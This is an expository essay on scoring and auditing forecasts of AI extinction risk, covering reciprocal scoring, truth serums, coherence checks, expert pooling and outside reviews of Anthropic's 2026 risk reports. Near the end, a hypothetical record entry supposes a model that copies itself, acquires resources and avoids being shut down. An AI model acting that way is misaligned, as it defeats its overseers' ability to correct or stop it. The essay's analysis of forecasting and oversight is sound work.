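Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters without using the outcome. Organisers divide forecasters with strong records into two separate teams and pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. LEAP's question about panellists' votes uses a similar idea.

Forecasters who are rewarded for matching each other may all settle on an easy answer. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with three forecasters who estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Anna, Bob and Charlie win a prize if they all give the same number. They could all answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. Once they settle on any of these, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But suppose Bob and Charlie know that at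 least one forecaster will always do the careful work, and that anyone who does it will reach the same number. Then only the careful answer can win, so all three have a reason to do the work.

The paper also gives a more general model, in which a forecaster tries to maximise

U = −α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e)

The forecast is f, the truth is θ, and the average forecast of the others is f̄. α measures how much the forecaster cares about being right, π is the size of the prize, and C(e) is the cost of effort e. More effort gives the forecaster a more precise signal of the truth. If everyone's signal is unbiased, each forecaster's best guess of the truth is also their best guess of the others' average forecast, so they should report it honestly. A bigger prize then leads forecasters to put in more effort, even though nobody ever observes θ.

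The same formula applies to a forecaster who believes extinction has a 3% chance and expects everyone else to say 0.4%. If the prize matters three times as much to them as the truth, their best report is 0.25 × 3% + 0.75 × 0.4%, or about 1.1%. The prize gives this forecaster an incentive to hide most of the disagreement that an auditor would like to see.

Karger and colleagues discuss the related problem of private information. A forecaster who has read an important article in an obscure language has an incentive to ignore it if the other team won't know about it. They propose large teams, because if each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Large teams help much less with knowledge that takes years of work in AI to acquire, since everyone on a team of generalists will probably lack it. To deter collusion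 and laziness, they suggest anonymous teams, visible contributions to discussion, and separate prizes for good explanations.

### How reciprocal scoring performed

In June 2021 the same researchers tested the method on questions that would soon resolve. They asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group could win $100 for accuracy, another for coming close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a third entered a random draw. The table gives median errors in standard deviations relative to the third group's mean, so lower numbers are better.

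| Group | People | Error of central forecast | Error of full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored against the outcome | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored against superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring worked about as well as ordinary scoring for central forecasts and slightly worse for full ranges (p = 0.03). Both clearly beat the random draw. But the superforecasters on the panel were competing for an accuracy prize, so the answers everyone else was trying to match were still scored against real outcomes. When two teams predict each other's views on extinction in 2100, neither team is scored that way. The experiment supports the claim that people will work as hard to match a good panel as to match the facts, but it provides little evidence about how good the panel will be.

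A second study came closer to the intended use. In the summer of 2020, two teams, each with about a dozen accurate forecasters, spent two weeks estimating how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year, and how many fewer would die under each of 13 policies or packages of policies. The teams did not communicate, but they ranked the policies very similarly (correlation 0.83). In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 participants said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said their reports had sometimes differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average.

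The forecasters' median forecast was 280,000 deaths in 2020, and the reported total was just under 379,000. The main weakness of reciprocal scoring is that it does not penalize errors that the teams share. If the other team's median was about 280,000, a forecaster who gave exactly the right number would have lost money for being 99,000 above that median. The forecasters' stated ranges were more useful here than their agreement, since the reported total was close to the number they thought deaths had a 75% chance of staying below.

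One advantage of reciprocal scoring over conditional trees is that it can separate a policy's effect from the events that prompt it. Governments tend to impose mask mandates when a pandemic is bad, so a forecaster may expect more deaths if there is a mandate, even while believing that masks save lives. Because reciprocal scoring doesn't require anyone to observe the result, organisers can ask what would happen if a government imposed a mandate immediately, with everything else unchanged. They could ask the same question about a pause in AI development, which governments might order in response to frightening events.

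In their 2022 proposals for tournaments on existential risk, Karger and colleagues treat predictions of other people's predictions as a "silver standard", below the gold standard of actual outcomes. Organisers would pair every long-range question with a question about the other team's median, so that participants get feedback in days. Karger and colleagues propose trusting these scores only where they reduce random variation, reduce bias or predict something observable. There is some evidence that the scores meet the last condition when used to identify skilled forecasters. According to *the forecasting proficiency test*, published by Telling the Future, scores of this kind are almost as effective for this purpose as scores based on actual outcomes.

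### Why the best predictors of others gave lower estimates

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used reciprocal scoring for its long-range questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that participants who were best at predicting others' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. The differences were large. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives these estimates of extinction from any cause by 2100:

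| Skill at predicting others | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Top fifth | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| Bottom fifth | 7% | 32% |

The paper suggests that people who are good at predicting what others will say plausibly understand their opponents' arguments best, which would be a reason to trust their lower figures. This is the tournament's strongest argument for the sceptics. It also fits what Karger and colleagues found, which is that strong proponents of AI risk expected other people's long-range forecasts to be higher than they were.

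People could also have produced this pattern just by assuming that others think as they do. The superforecasters' median was 1%, so someone who believes 0.1% and assumes they agree misses by less than a percentage point, while someone who believes 30% may miss by 29. If the organisers measure the miss in percentage points, no guess can be more than one point too low, so the worst scores will go mainly to people with high estimates, whether or not their own estimates of the risk are right.

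Superforecasters did better than experts at this task overall, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups predicted experts equally well. Superforecasters are a fairly small community who have spent years discussing forecasts together, so their advantage may come from knowing one another.

The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between short-range accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk, but this seems to be only weak evidence against trusting the low estimates. Suppose skill at predicting others had a correlation of 0.3 with accuracy and 0.3 with low estimates of risk. If nothing else linked accuracy to low estimates, their correlation would be only 0.09, which is too small to detect among 169 people.

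A better test would be to have everyone predict the estimates of a group whose median is high, such as leaders in AI safety. If projection explains the pattern, worried participants should predict that group's estimates best. If participants with low estimates are still more accurate, they probably do understand their opponents better.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Reciprocal scoring pays people for agreeing with the crowd, which discourages anyone with an unusual opinion. The psychologist Drazen Prelec designed a method in 2004 that can reward minority answers. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts what share of people will give each possible answer. Someone who gives answer k receives

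score = ln(x_k / y_k) + Σ_j x_j ln(p_j / x_j)

where x is the share of people who actually gave an answer, y is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and p is this respondent's own prediction. The first term rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. The second, a sum over all the answers, rewards accurate predictions and is zero when they are perfect.

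Suppose ten people say whether they think AI has more than a 1% chance of causing human extinction. Four say yes and predict that 40% of people will say yes. The other six say no and predict that 20% will say yes.

| | Said yes | Said no |
|---|---|---|
| Actual share | 40% | 60% |
| Geometric mean of predicted shares | 26.4% | 71.3% |
| First term | ln(0.40 / 0.264) = 0.42 | ln(0.60 / 0.713) = −0.17 |
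| Second term | 0 | −0.10 |
| Total | 0.42 | −0.28 |

"Yes" wins here although most people said no. The scheme encourages honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Those who think "no" expect 80% of people to answer no, and they know that the yes camp predicts only 60%. They therefore expect "no" to be surprisingly common, which would give them a first term of about +0.06 if they answer truthfully and −0.14 if they falsely say yes. Both camps expect to do best by telling the truth, even though only one of them can be right about the shares.

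Karger and colleagues cite an experiment in which Prelec's method made answers to online surveys more honest. But the proof that honesty is the best strategy assumes that respondents have the same prior beliefs and differ only in the information they have received since. Evidence from the adversarial collaboration suggests that the two sides of the argument over AI have different prior beliefs. A high score also doesn't mean that an answer is correct. The four people who said yes won because the others had underestimated how many would say yes.

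### Markets that settle themselves

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) applies the same reasoning to a market. Traders report a probability one after another, and the market may close at random after each report. The organisers then pay all but a few traders according to how well their reports match the last one. If the final probability is q, a report of p scores q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p), which is highest when p equals q. With a final probability of 4%, a report of 3% scores −0.170 and a report of 1% scores −0.194. No trader knows who will be last, so each should try to report what a later, better-informed trader would conclude.

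The last trader's report stands in for the truth because that trader has seen everyone else's reports. This works if traders put real information into their reports. But if they all expect one another to repeat the opening price, each does best by repeating it too, and the price never changes.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) argues that the name is misleading, since all trading goes through a central market maker and the scheme amounts to people predicting their peers in sequence. It is more critical of ordinary markets that settle at their own final price. Researchers once ran a market on whether scientific studies would replicate, but the replications took too long, so they paid traders based on the final prices. Those prices later proved to have predicted 75% of the results correctly. This is weak evidence for self-resolving markets, because the traders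 had thought they were betting on the replications. If they had known that only the price mattered, they would have had no fundamental value to trade on, as in a bubble.

### Testing whether the answers fit together

Coherence tests need neither an outcome nor a panel. An auditor asks one person several related questions and checks the answers against the rules of probability. Here is a hypothetical set, with one way to repair it:

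| Question | Original answer | Repaired answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction by 2050 | 3% | 3% |
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 2% | 3.2% |
| AI does not cause extinction by 2100 | 97% | 96.8% |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 80% | 80% |
| AI causes extinction by 2100, if AGI arrives by then | 5% | 3.9% |

The original answers make extinction by 2050 more likely than extinction by 2100, and the second and third answers add up to 99% instead of 100%. If AGI were the only possible cause of extinction, the chance of extinction by 2100 should be 80% × 5%, or 4%, instead of 2%. The repaired column shows the coherent set of answers that minimizes the sum of squared changes from the original answers.

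People who volunteer to forecast do make errors of this kind. One participant in the 2022 tournament recalled that others gave an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, and that someone estimated that fewer than 100 people would ever live in the future.

Correcting inconsistent probabilities can guarantee a forecaster a better score, even when the outcome is unknown. For example, probabilities of 2% for extinction and 97% for survival add up to only 99%, and a forecaster could change them to 2.5% and 97.5%. If humanity survives, the sum of the two Brier scores, where lower is better, falls from 0.00130 to 0.00125. If it doesn't, the sum falls from 1.90130 to 1.90125. The improvement is only 0.00005 either way, so removing the inconsistency hardly matters for accuracy.

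The smallest repair also isn't necessarily the best one. Someone who thought hard about the conditional estimate of 5% and guessed the 2% should probably keep the 5% and raise the 2% to 4%. Someone who did the opposite should keep the 2% and lower the 5% to 2.5%. Both repairs satisfy the rule, but their answers to the main question differ by a factor of two. An auditor should therefore show people the conflict, ask them to resolve it, and record which answer they chose to change.

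### AI systems as forecasters

People remember their earlier answers, so anyone who has just given extinction a 3% chance will give survival 97% without rethinking the question. A language model can answer each question in a fresh conversation, without seeing its other answers, so an auditor can ask it the same question in thousands of forms and see how much the answers vary.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) turns the rules of probability into automatic tests. A model should give the same probability when a question is paraphrased, and if one event implies another, the model should not give the first a higher probability. Another rule is that the probabilities of two events should add up to the probability of at least one plus the probability of both. Suppose a model gives AGI by 2040 a 50% chance, a war between great powers by then 20%, at least one of the two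 60%, and both 15%. The first pair adds up to 70% and the second to 75%, so the answers fail the test. The paper measures such failures by the amount a trader could win betting against the model at its own odds, as in a Dutch book. It also found that more consistent models tended to have better Brier scores.

When researchers trained a fairly small model (8 billion parameters) on forecasting questions, its long-term predictions became much more consistent with one another. This may reflect better judgement, but a developer could get a perfect result on the simplest consistency test by having a program calculate the chance of survival as 100% minus the chance of extinction. The more directly developers train for consistency, the less an auditor can learn about the forecasts from a good result.

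AI systems have also nearly caught up with the best human forecasters on short-range questions. In a tournament that Metaculus ran from January to April 2026, a team of leading AI forecasters and a team of ten professionals answered the same 99 questions, all of which resolved by May. The AI team's average score against the professionals was −1.25, where zero means equal accuracy. The 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the difference was not statistically significant. In the previous comparison, in the second quarter of 2025, the score was −20.03. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still outscored every AI system, but AI companies have released stronger models since then, so that lead may be gone.

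A good record on questions such as how many cars Tesla will deliver next quarter is no better evidence that an AI system can forecast extinction than that a superforecaster can. The system's forecasts also depend on its instructions. Metaculus tells its own AI forecasters to put extra weight on the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". That is sensible advice for questions that resolve within months. But the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration started from the same view, so asking for P(doom) with these instructions would build their main assumption into the answer.

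Asking a model the same question in thousands of ways can't remove an assumption that affects every answer. A model that always gives extinction a 0.4% chance and survival 99.6% passes the same consistency tests as one that always gives 3% and 97%, but at least one of them is wrong.

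## Whether policy should rely on the numbers, and what could replace them

Forecasters whose probabilities are coherent can still disagree about the risk of extinction by a factor of ten or more. A government considering restrictions on AI has to decide what to do with such estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, advise governments not to rely on them at all. Others want to keep the numbers or replace them with something that shows how little anyone knows.

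### Reasons that a sceptic could check

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government owes its citizens reasons they can examine when its policies burden them. Stopping companies from releasing AI models openly burdens everyone who benefits from those models. If the government's reason is a probability, the forecaster has to be able to justify that probability to a sceptic. A tipster at a horse race doesn't have to explain the odds, because people are free to ignore them.

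They see three ways to do this. One is to count similar past cases, but extinction by AI has no good reference class. Another is to calculate the probability from a reliable model of the world, as scientists do for asteroids. Astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones that nobody has observed, and data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. The nearest equivalent for AI is estimating how much computing power AGI would need by comparing it with the human brain. That estimate rests on much shakier assumptions and doesn't address whether people would lose control of such a system.

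The remaining way is to point to a good forecasting record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that you can't tell from a record whether someone exaggerates very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a probability below 1%. The two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show with 95% confidence that the unrestricted forecaster is better under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

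Those totals are so large mainly because the forecasters answer different questions, so luck on ordinary events hides the small difference on rare ones. If both answer the same questions, their scores differ only on events with a chance below 1%, and roughly 100,000 questions are enough under either score. Only about 1,000 of those questions concern such rare events, so organisers could ask just those. That would still be a big project, but it could detect the error. The harder problem is that a good record on a thousand questions about rare events such as floods and bank failures might not carry over to forecasts of extinction by AI.

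Narayanan and Kapoor also thought that if anyone's estimates deserved trust, superforecasters' did, because earlier research had found superforecasters more accurate than domain experts. The first 38 results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which came out after their essay, showed no such advantage.

### Decisions without a stated number

A decision can depend on a probability that nobody has stated. Suppose a programme of outside testing would cost $20 billion and cut the chance of a $10 trillion AI disaster by a quarter. Its expected benefit exceeds its cost if the chance of disaster without it is above 0.8%. An official who rejects the programme as too expensive is acting as if the chance were lower than that.

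Narayanan and Kapoor make such judgements too. They want policies that help "even if the risk is negligible", and they say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist with a P(doom) of 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that about a thousand times too high for an optimist, which implies a limit near 0.015%. Their judgement requires some idea of which estimates are high, though it is not itself an estimate of the risk.

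Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies to the essay by arguing that numbers make claims about the future clearer than words such as "negligible", which people interpret very differently. Hickman, who worked for Metaculus, imagines a sceptic who puts the chance of extinction by AI at one in a million, and the chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day at 1%. If the attack happened, the sceptic would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand. These figures are incoherent, because a 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand already contributes one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's whole estimate. Hickman calls the change a tenfold update, so the raised estimate may have been meant to be one in 100,000. If the sceptic had only said that extinction was "very unlikely" and that an attack would be "worrying", nobody could have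 found the mistake.

But correcting the mistake wouldn't show that one in a million was a good estimate. Hickman also points to Metaculus forecasts of a Russian invasion of Ukraine, which rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, while some newspapers were still saying Russia would not invade. That is a good argument for forecasting wars but little support for P(doom) estimates, because the invasion question had a precedent in Russia's earlier attack on Ukraine and resolved within weeks.

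A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. The essay responds by placing the burden of proof on people who want to limit others' freedom. That is a defensible political principle, but it doesn't follow from the unreliability of forecasts. Someone who thinks AI companies are endangering the public without its consent could place the burden on the companies instead.

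Another reader pointed out that even an accurate P(doom) can mislead policymakers, because it may already assume the policies they are deciding whether to adopt. If astronomers expected engineers to deflect any dangerous asteroid in time, they would put the chance of a catastrophic strike near zero, but it would be absurd to cancel the deflection programme for that reason. A forecaster may likewise give extinction by AI a 2% chance because they expect strict regulation. A government needs to know the probability with a policy and the probability without it, and a single P(doom) doesn't supply either. The reader doubted that anyone could define the probability without a policy for AI, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development.

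### Belief and Plausibility

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes asking experts not only for the probability of a catastrophe but also how strong the evidence is that it will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The answers produce two numbers used in Dempster–Shafer theory, a branch of mathematics. Belief is the strength of the evidence for an event, and plausibility is 100% minus the strength of the evidence against it.

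Lohn explains Belief and Plausibility with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank, and you know nothing about the other three. Your Belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6, because you know of only one star. The Plausibility is 4/6, because the three unseen faces could also have stars.

Lohn writes this as a triplet of certainty for, certainty against and ignorance, which add up to 1. For the die it is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. To get a probability, Lohn divides the first number by the sum of the first two, which gives 1/3. This assumes that the hidden faces resemble the visible ones. Someone who thought each hidden face equally likely to be a star or a blank would get 5/12, or about 42%.

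The same probability can come from very different triplets. In the adversarial collaboration, the concerned group began with a median of 25%. Two of the triplets that would produce it are:

- [0.25, 0.75, 0], from someone who knows everything relevant and thinks the outcome is still partly random. Belief and Plausibility are both 25%.
- [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], from someone who knows almost nothing. Belief is 0.1% and Plausibility is 99.7%.

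Lohn also shows that the sceptics and the concerned group could have the same Belief even though their probabilities differed 250-fold. The triplets [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] both give a Belief of 0.05%, so the groups would disagree only about the case against catastrophe. But Lohn expects that the concerned group's certainty in catastrophe would be higher than the sceptics', because its participants wrote positive reasons to expect extinction, such as what happened to other species.

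The two extra questions take little effort to answer, and the answers could show whether a high estimate comes from evidence or from a lack of it. However, Lohn accepts that policymakers should be as sceptical of these answers as they are of P(doom), and notes that analysts have had less practice giving them. A government also can't use Plausibility alone to decide which dangers to spend money on, because anyone who admits to knowing nothing about aliens should give an alien invasion a Plausibility close to 100%.

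### Combining experts who conflict

Suppose expert A is 15% certain of catastrophe and expert B is 20% certain. If both are certain of the opposite for the remainder, their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. An analyst who treats them as independent sources multiplies each part of one triplet by each part of the other:

- Both point to catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03.
- Both point to no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68.
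- They contradict each other: 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29.

Dempster's rule discards the contradictory 0.29 and divides the rest by 0.71, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0]. Yager's rule counts the contradiction as ignorance and gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. The table shows the combined Belief and Plausibility under other readings of the same two experts.

| What the remaining 85% and 80% mean | Dempster's rule | Yager's rule |
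|---|---|---|
| Certainty that there will be no catastrophe | 4.2% to 4.2% | 3% to 32% |
| The same, but the analyst thinks each expert only 30% reliable | 7.8% to 58% | 7.6% to 59% |
| Ignorance | 32% to 100% | 32% to 100% |

The combined Belief ranges from 3% to 32%, even though the experts' 15% and 20% stay the same. If organisers ask only for a probability and leave analysts to guess the rest of the triplet, that guess will affect the result more than the choice of rule will.

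The best-known objection to Dempster's rule comes from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. In a version about AI, one expert is 99% certain that AI will bring great abundance and 1% certain that it will bring catastrophe. Another is 99% certain that AI will change very little and 1% certain of catastrophe. Catastrophe is the only outcome that neither expert rules out, so Dempster's rule discards the others and makes catastrophe 100% certain. Yager's rule gives catastrophe a Belief of 0.01% and a Plausibility of 100%, which at least shows that the experts disagree almost completely.

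The absurd result depends on each expert assigning zero probability to what the other expects. If the analyst treats both experts as 90% reliable and assigns the remaining 10% to ignorance, Dempster's rule gives catastrophe a Belief of about 1%. This is a good reason to discount every expert at least a little, but the analyst still has to choose the discount.

Both rules also assume that the experts have separate evidence. Ten experts who are each 15% certain of catastrophe and otherwise ignorant have a combined Belief of 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or 80%. If all ten got their 15% from the same book, the combined Belief should stay at 15%. For experts who share their evidence, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which takes the geometric mean of each part of the triplets and rescales the results to add up to 1. With no ignorance, this is the same as the geometric mean of odds. Logarithmic pooling is usually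 the better choice for specialists in AI risk, because they have mostly read the same arguments.

Another drawback of Yager's rule is that, with more than two experts, the result depends on the order in which they are added. If expert C is 10% certain of catastrophe and 90% certain of no catastrophe, the combined Belief is 3.2% when the analyst adds C last and 4.2% when the analyst adds A last. Lohn acknowledges that having several rules with varied and sometimes paradoxical results is an important shortcoming.

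### Ranges of probability and rules for choosing

A simpler way to admit ignorance is to give a range, such as 0.4% to 10%, which philosophers call an imprecise probability. Someone with that range would buy a ticket that pays £1 if the event happens for 0.4 pence or less, sell one for 10 pence or more, and refuse to trade at prices in between. New evidence moves both ends of this range. If it doubles the odds, the range becomes 0.8% to 18%. A range from 0% to 100% expresses the most ignorance, but ordinary evidence can't move either end, so the range never narrows.

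A government may not need anything narrower. In the earlier example of a $10 trillion disaster, it might have three policies to choose from. Outside testing costs $20 billion and removes a quarter of the risk, and delaying the most advanced AI systems costs $200 billion and removes half. The table gives each policy's cost plus the expected loss from the remaining risk, in billions of dollars.

| Policy | If the risk is 0.4% | If it is 3% | If it is 10% |
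|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 40 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Outside testing | 50 | 245 | 770 |
| Delay | 220 | 350 | 700 |

Adding no new rules is cheapest if the risk is below 0.8%, testing is cheapest between 0.8% and 7.2%, and delay is cheapest above that. Two officials who put the risk at 1% and 7% should therefore both choose testing. But if estimates range from 0.4% to 10%, each policy is cheapest for part of that range, and the government needs another way to choose between them.

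The most cautious rule, often called maximin, is to choose the policy with the best worst case. All three policies do worst at 10%, the top of the range, and delay costs least there, so the rule favors delay. In effect, the choice depends only on that one number. If the range ended at 7%, the rule would favor testing, which would cost $545 billion, compared with $550 billion for delay.

Minimax regret selects the policy with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse a policy does than the best one available. With no new rules, the government could be $300 billion worse off than with the best policy, if the risk is 10%. With delay it could be $180 billion worse off, if the risk is 0.4%. Testing is never more than $70 billion worse than the best policy, so the rule selects testing. But adding an option that nobody would choose can change the result. Suppose someone proposes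 a ban that costs $550 billion and removes all of the risk. The ban would be the best policy at 10%, which raises the maximum regret for testing to $220 billion. The maximum for delay is still $180 billion, so the rule now selects delay, even though the ban has by far the largest maximum regret.

A government can also set a limit on the expected cost and choose the policy that stays within it over the widest range of risk levels. With a limit of $500 billion, that policy is testing, which stays within the limit up to a risk of 6.4%, compared with 6% for delay and 5% for no new rules. With a limit of $750 billion, it is delay, which stays within the limit up to a risk of 11%. The choice of limit has to be defended, just as a probability would.

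Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and helpful even if the risk is negligible. Testing meets this standard if it has at least $20 billion of other benefits, such as catching security flaws and fraud. Testing is then better than no new rules at every probability, so the government can adopt it without settling the argument about P(doom). But the standard excludes delay even if the risk is 10%, when delay would be the cheapest option. The standard protects people from the cost of an unnecessary restriction but leaves them exposed if the risk is high.

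They also worry about reasoning from very large losses, which they compare to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness makes it rational to believe in God. If the disaster cost a hundred times as much, delay would be the cheapest policy at any risk above 0.072%, so every estimate from 0.4% to 10% would favor delay. For someone who counts all the people who might ever live, even a minute probability justifies almost any precaution. The decision then depends on how the loss is valued, and a better forecast would not change it.

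### What an outside review can check

AI companies have to judge such risks before governments do, and they often give their judgements in words. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* calls unknown severe and pervasive misalignment in its models "very unlikely", and supports this with claims labelled "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". In February the company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "very low", and it has since raised that rating to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Readers can't tell from these words how large the increase was.

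The same report discusses the danger that AI will speed up AI research faster than people can manage. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered a factor above two plausible.

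METR found the difference because it read both versions. It recalculated one of Anthropic's leading indicators, got an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

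METR also collected its own evidence. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the work, interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Using an index that combines many benchmarks, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Because METR published all of these, readers can see how much the headline figure depends on its choices.

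However, readers can't check everything. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could state its main conclusions freely and listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Such an assessment falls short of the public reasons that Narayanan and Kapoor ask for, but it is much better than the company's word alone, because an outsider has seen the evidence and readers know that part of it is missing.

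Outside reviews can also differ greatly in depth. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions. A reviewer who sees only the company's report can check whether its argument is coherent, but not whether the underlying data are correct.

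Even so, a reviewer can find an important gap in an argument. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February report, objected that the argument overlooked the possibility of AI greatly accelerating research before fully automating it. By August that possibility was the main issue. METR also questioned the report's use of a staff survey, because its own research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

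On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who had already concluded from her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy that the threshold had been crossed.

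Acting on expected progress is sensible if precautions take months to prepare. It also makes the company's announcement a forecast, and nobody can score a forecast that lacks a specific outcome, a deadline and a probability. The company could say that it was right if progress speeds up next year, or that it was only being cautious if progress slows.

### A record that an auditor could use

To audit a probability years later, someone needs more than the number. A usable record might look like this, with hypothetical figures:

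| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Date and author | 5 January 2027, a named forecaster, to be reviewed every January |
| Wording | AI directly causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, before 2101, if governments add no new rules |
| Probability and range | 3%, with a range from 0.5% to 10% |
| Reasons | The main evidence for and against, any base rates or steps used, and a list of evidence withheld and who has seen it |
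| Conditions for change | 9% if an outside evaluator finds by 2030 that a model can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down (10% likely), and 2.3% if not |

A government can tell from the assumption about new rules which risk the number describes, and from the range whether the forecaster would object to someone else using 1% or 8%. An auditor can use the conditions for change to check immediately whether the figures are coherent and, in 2030, whether the forecaster made the promised change.

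The record should also keep every earlier version. Anthropic updated its threshold for automated research between its two risk reports of 2026. There can be good reasons to change a threshold, but unless the old wording stays next to the new, readers can't tell whether the company changed its estimate of its progress or only the threshold.

A company could use the same form for judgements about the present. Anthropic's private estimate in August was just below two and more likely too high than too low, so the chance that the true value exceeded two was somewhat less than half. The public report could have given that chance as, say, 40%, and listed the indicator of 1.97 among the reasons. Someone who read "not yet by a factor of 2" would probably have guessed a chance much closer to zero.
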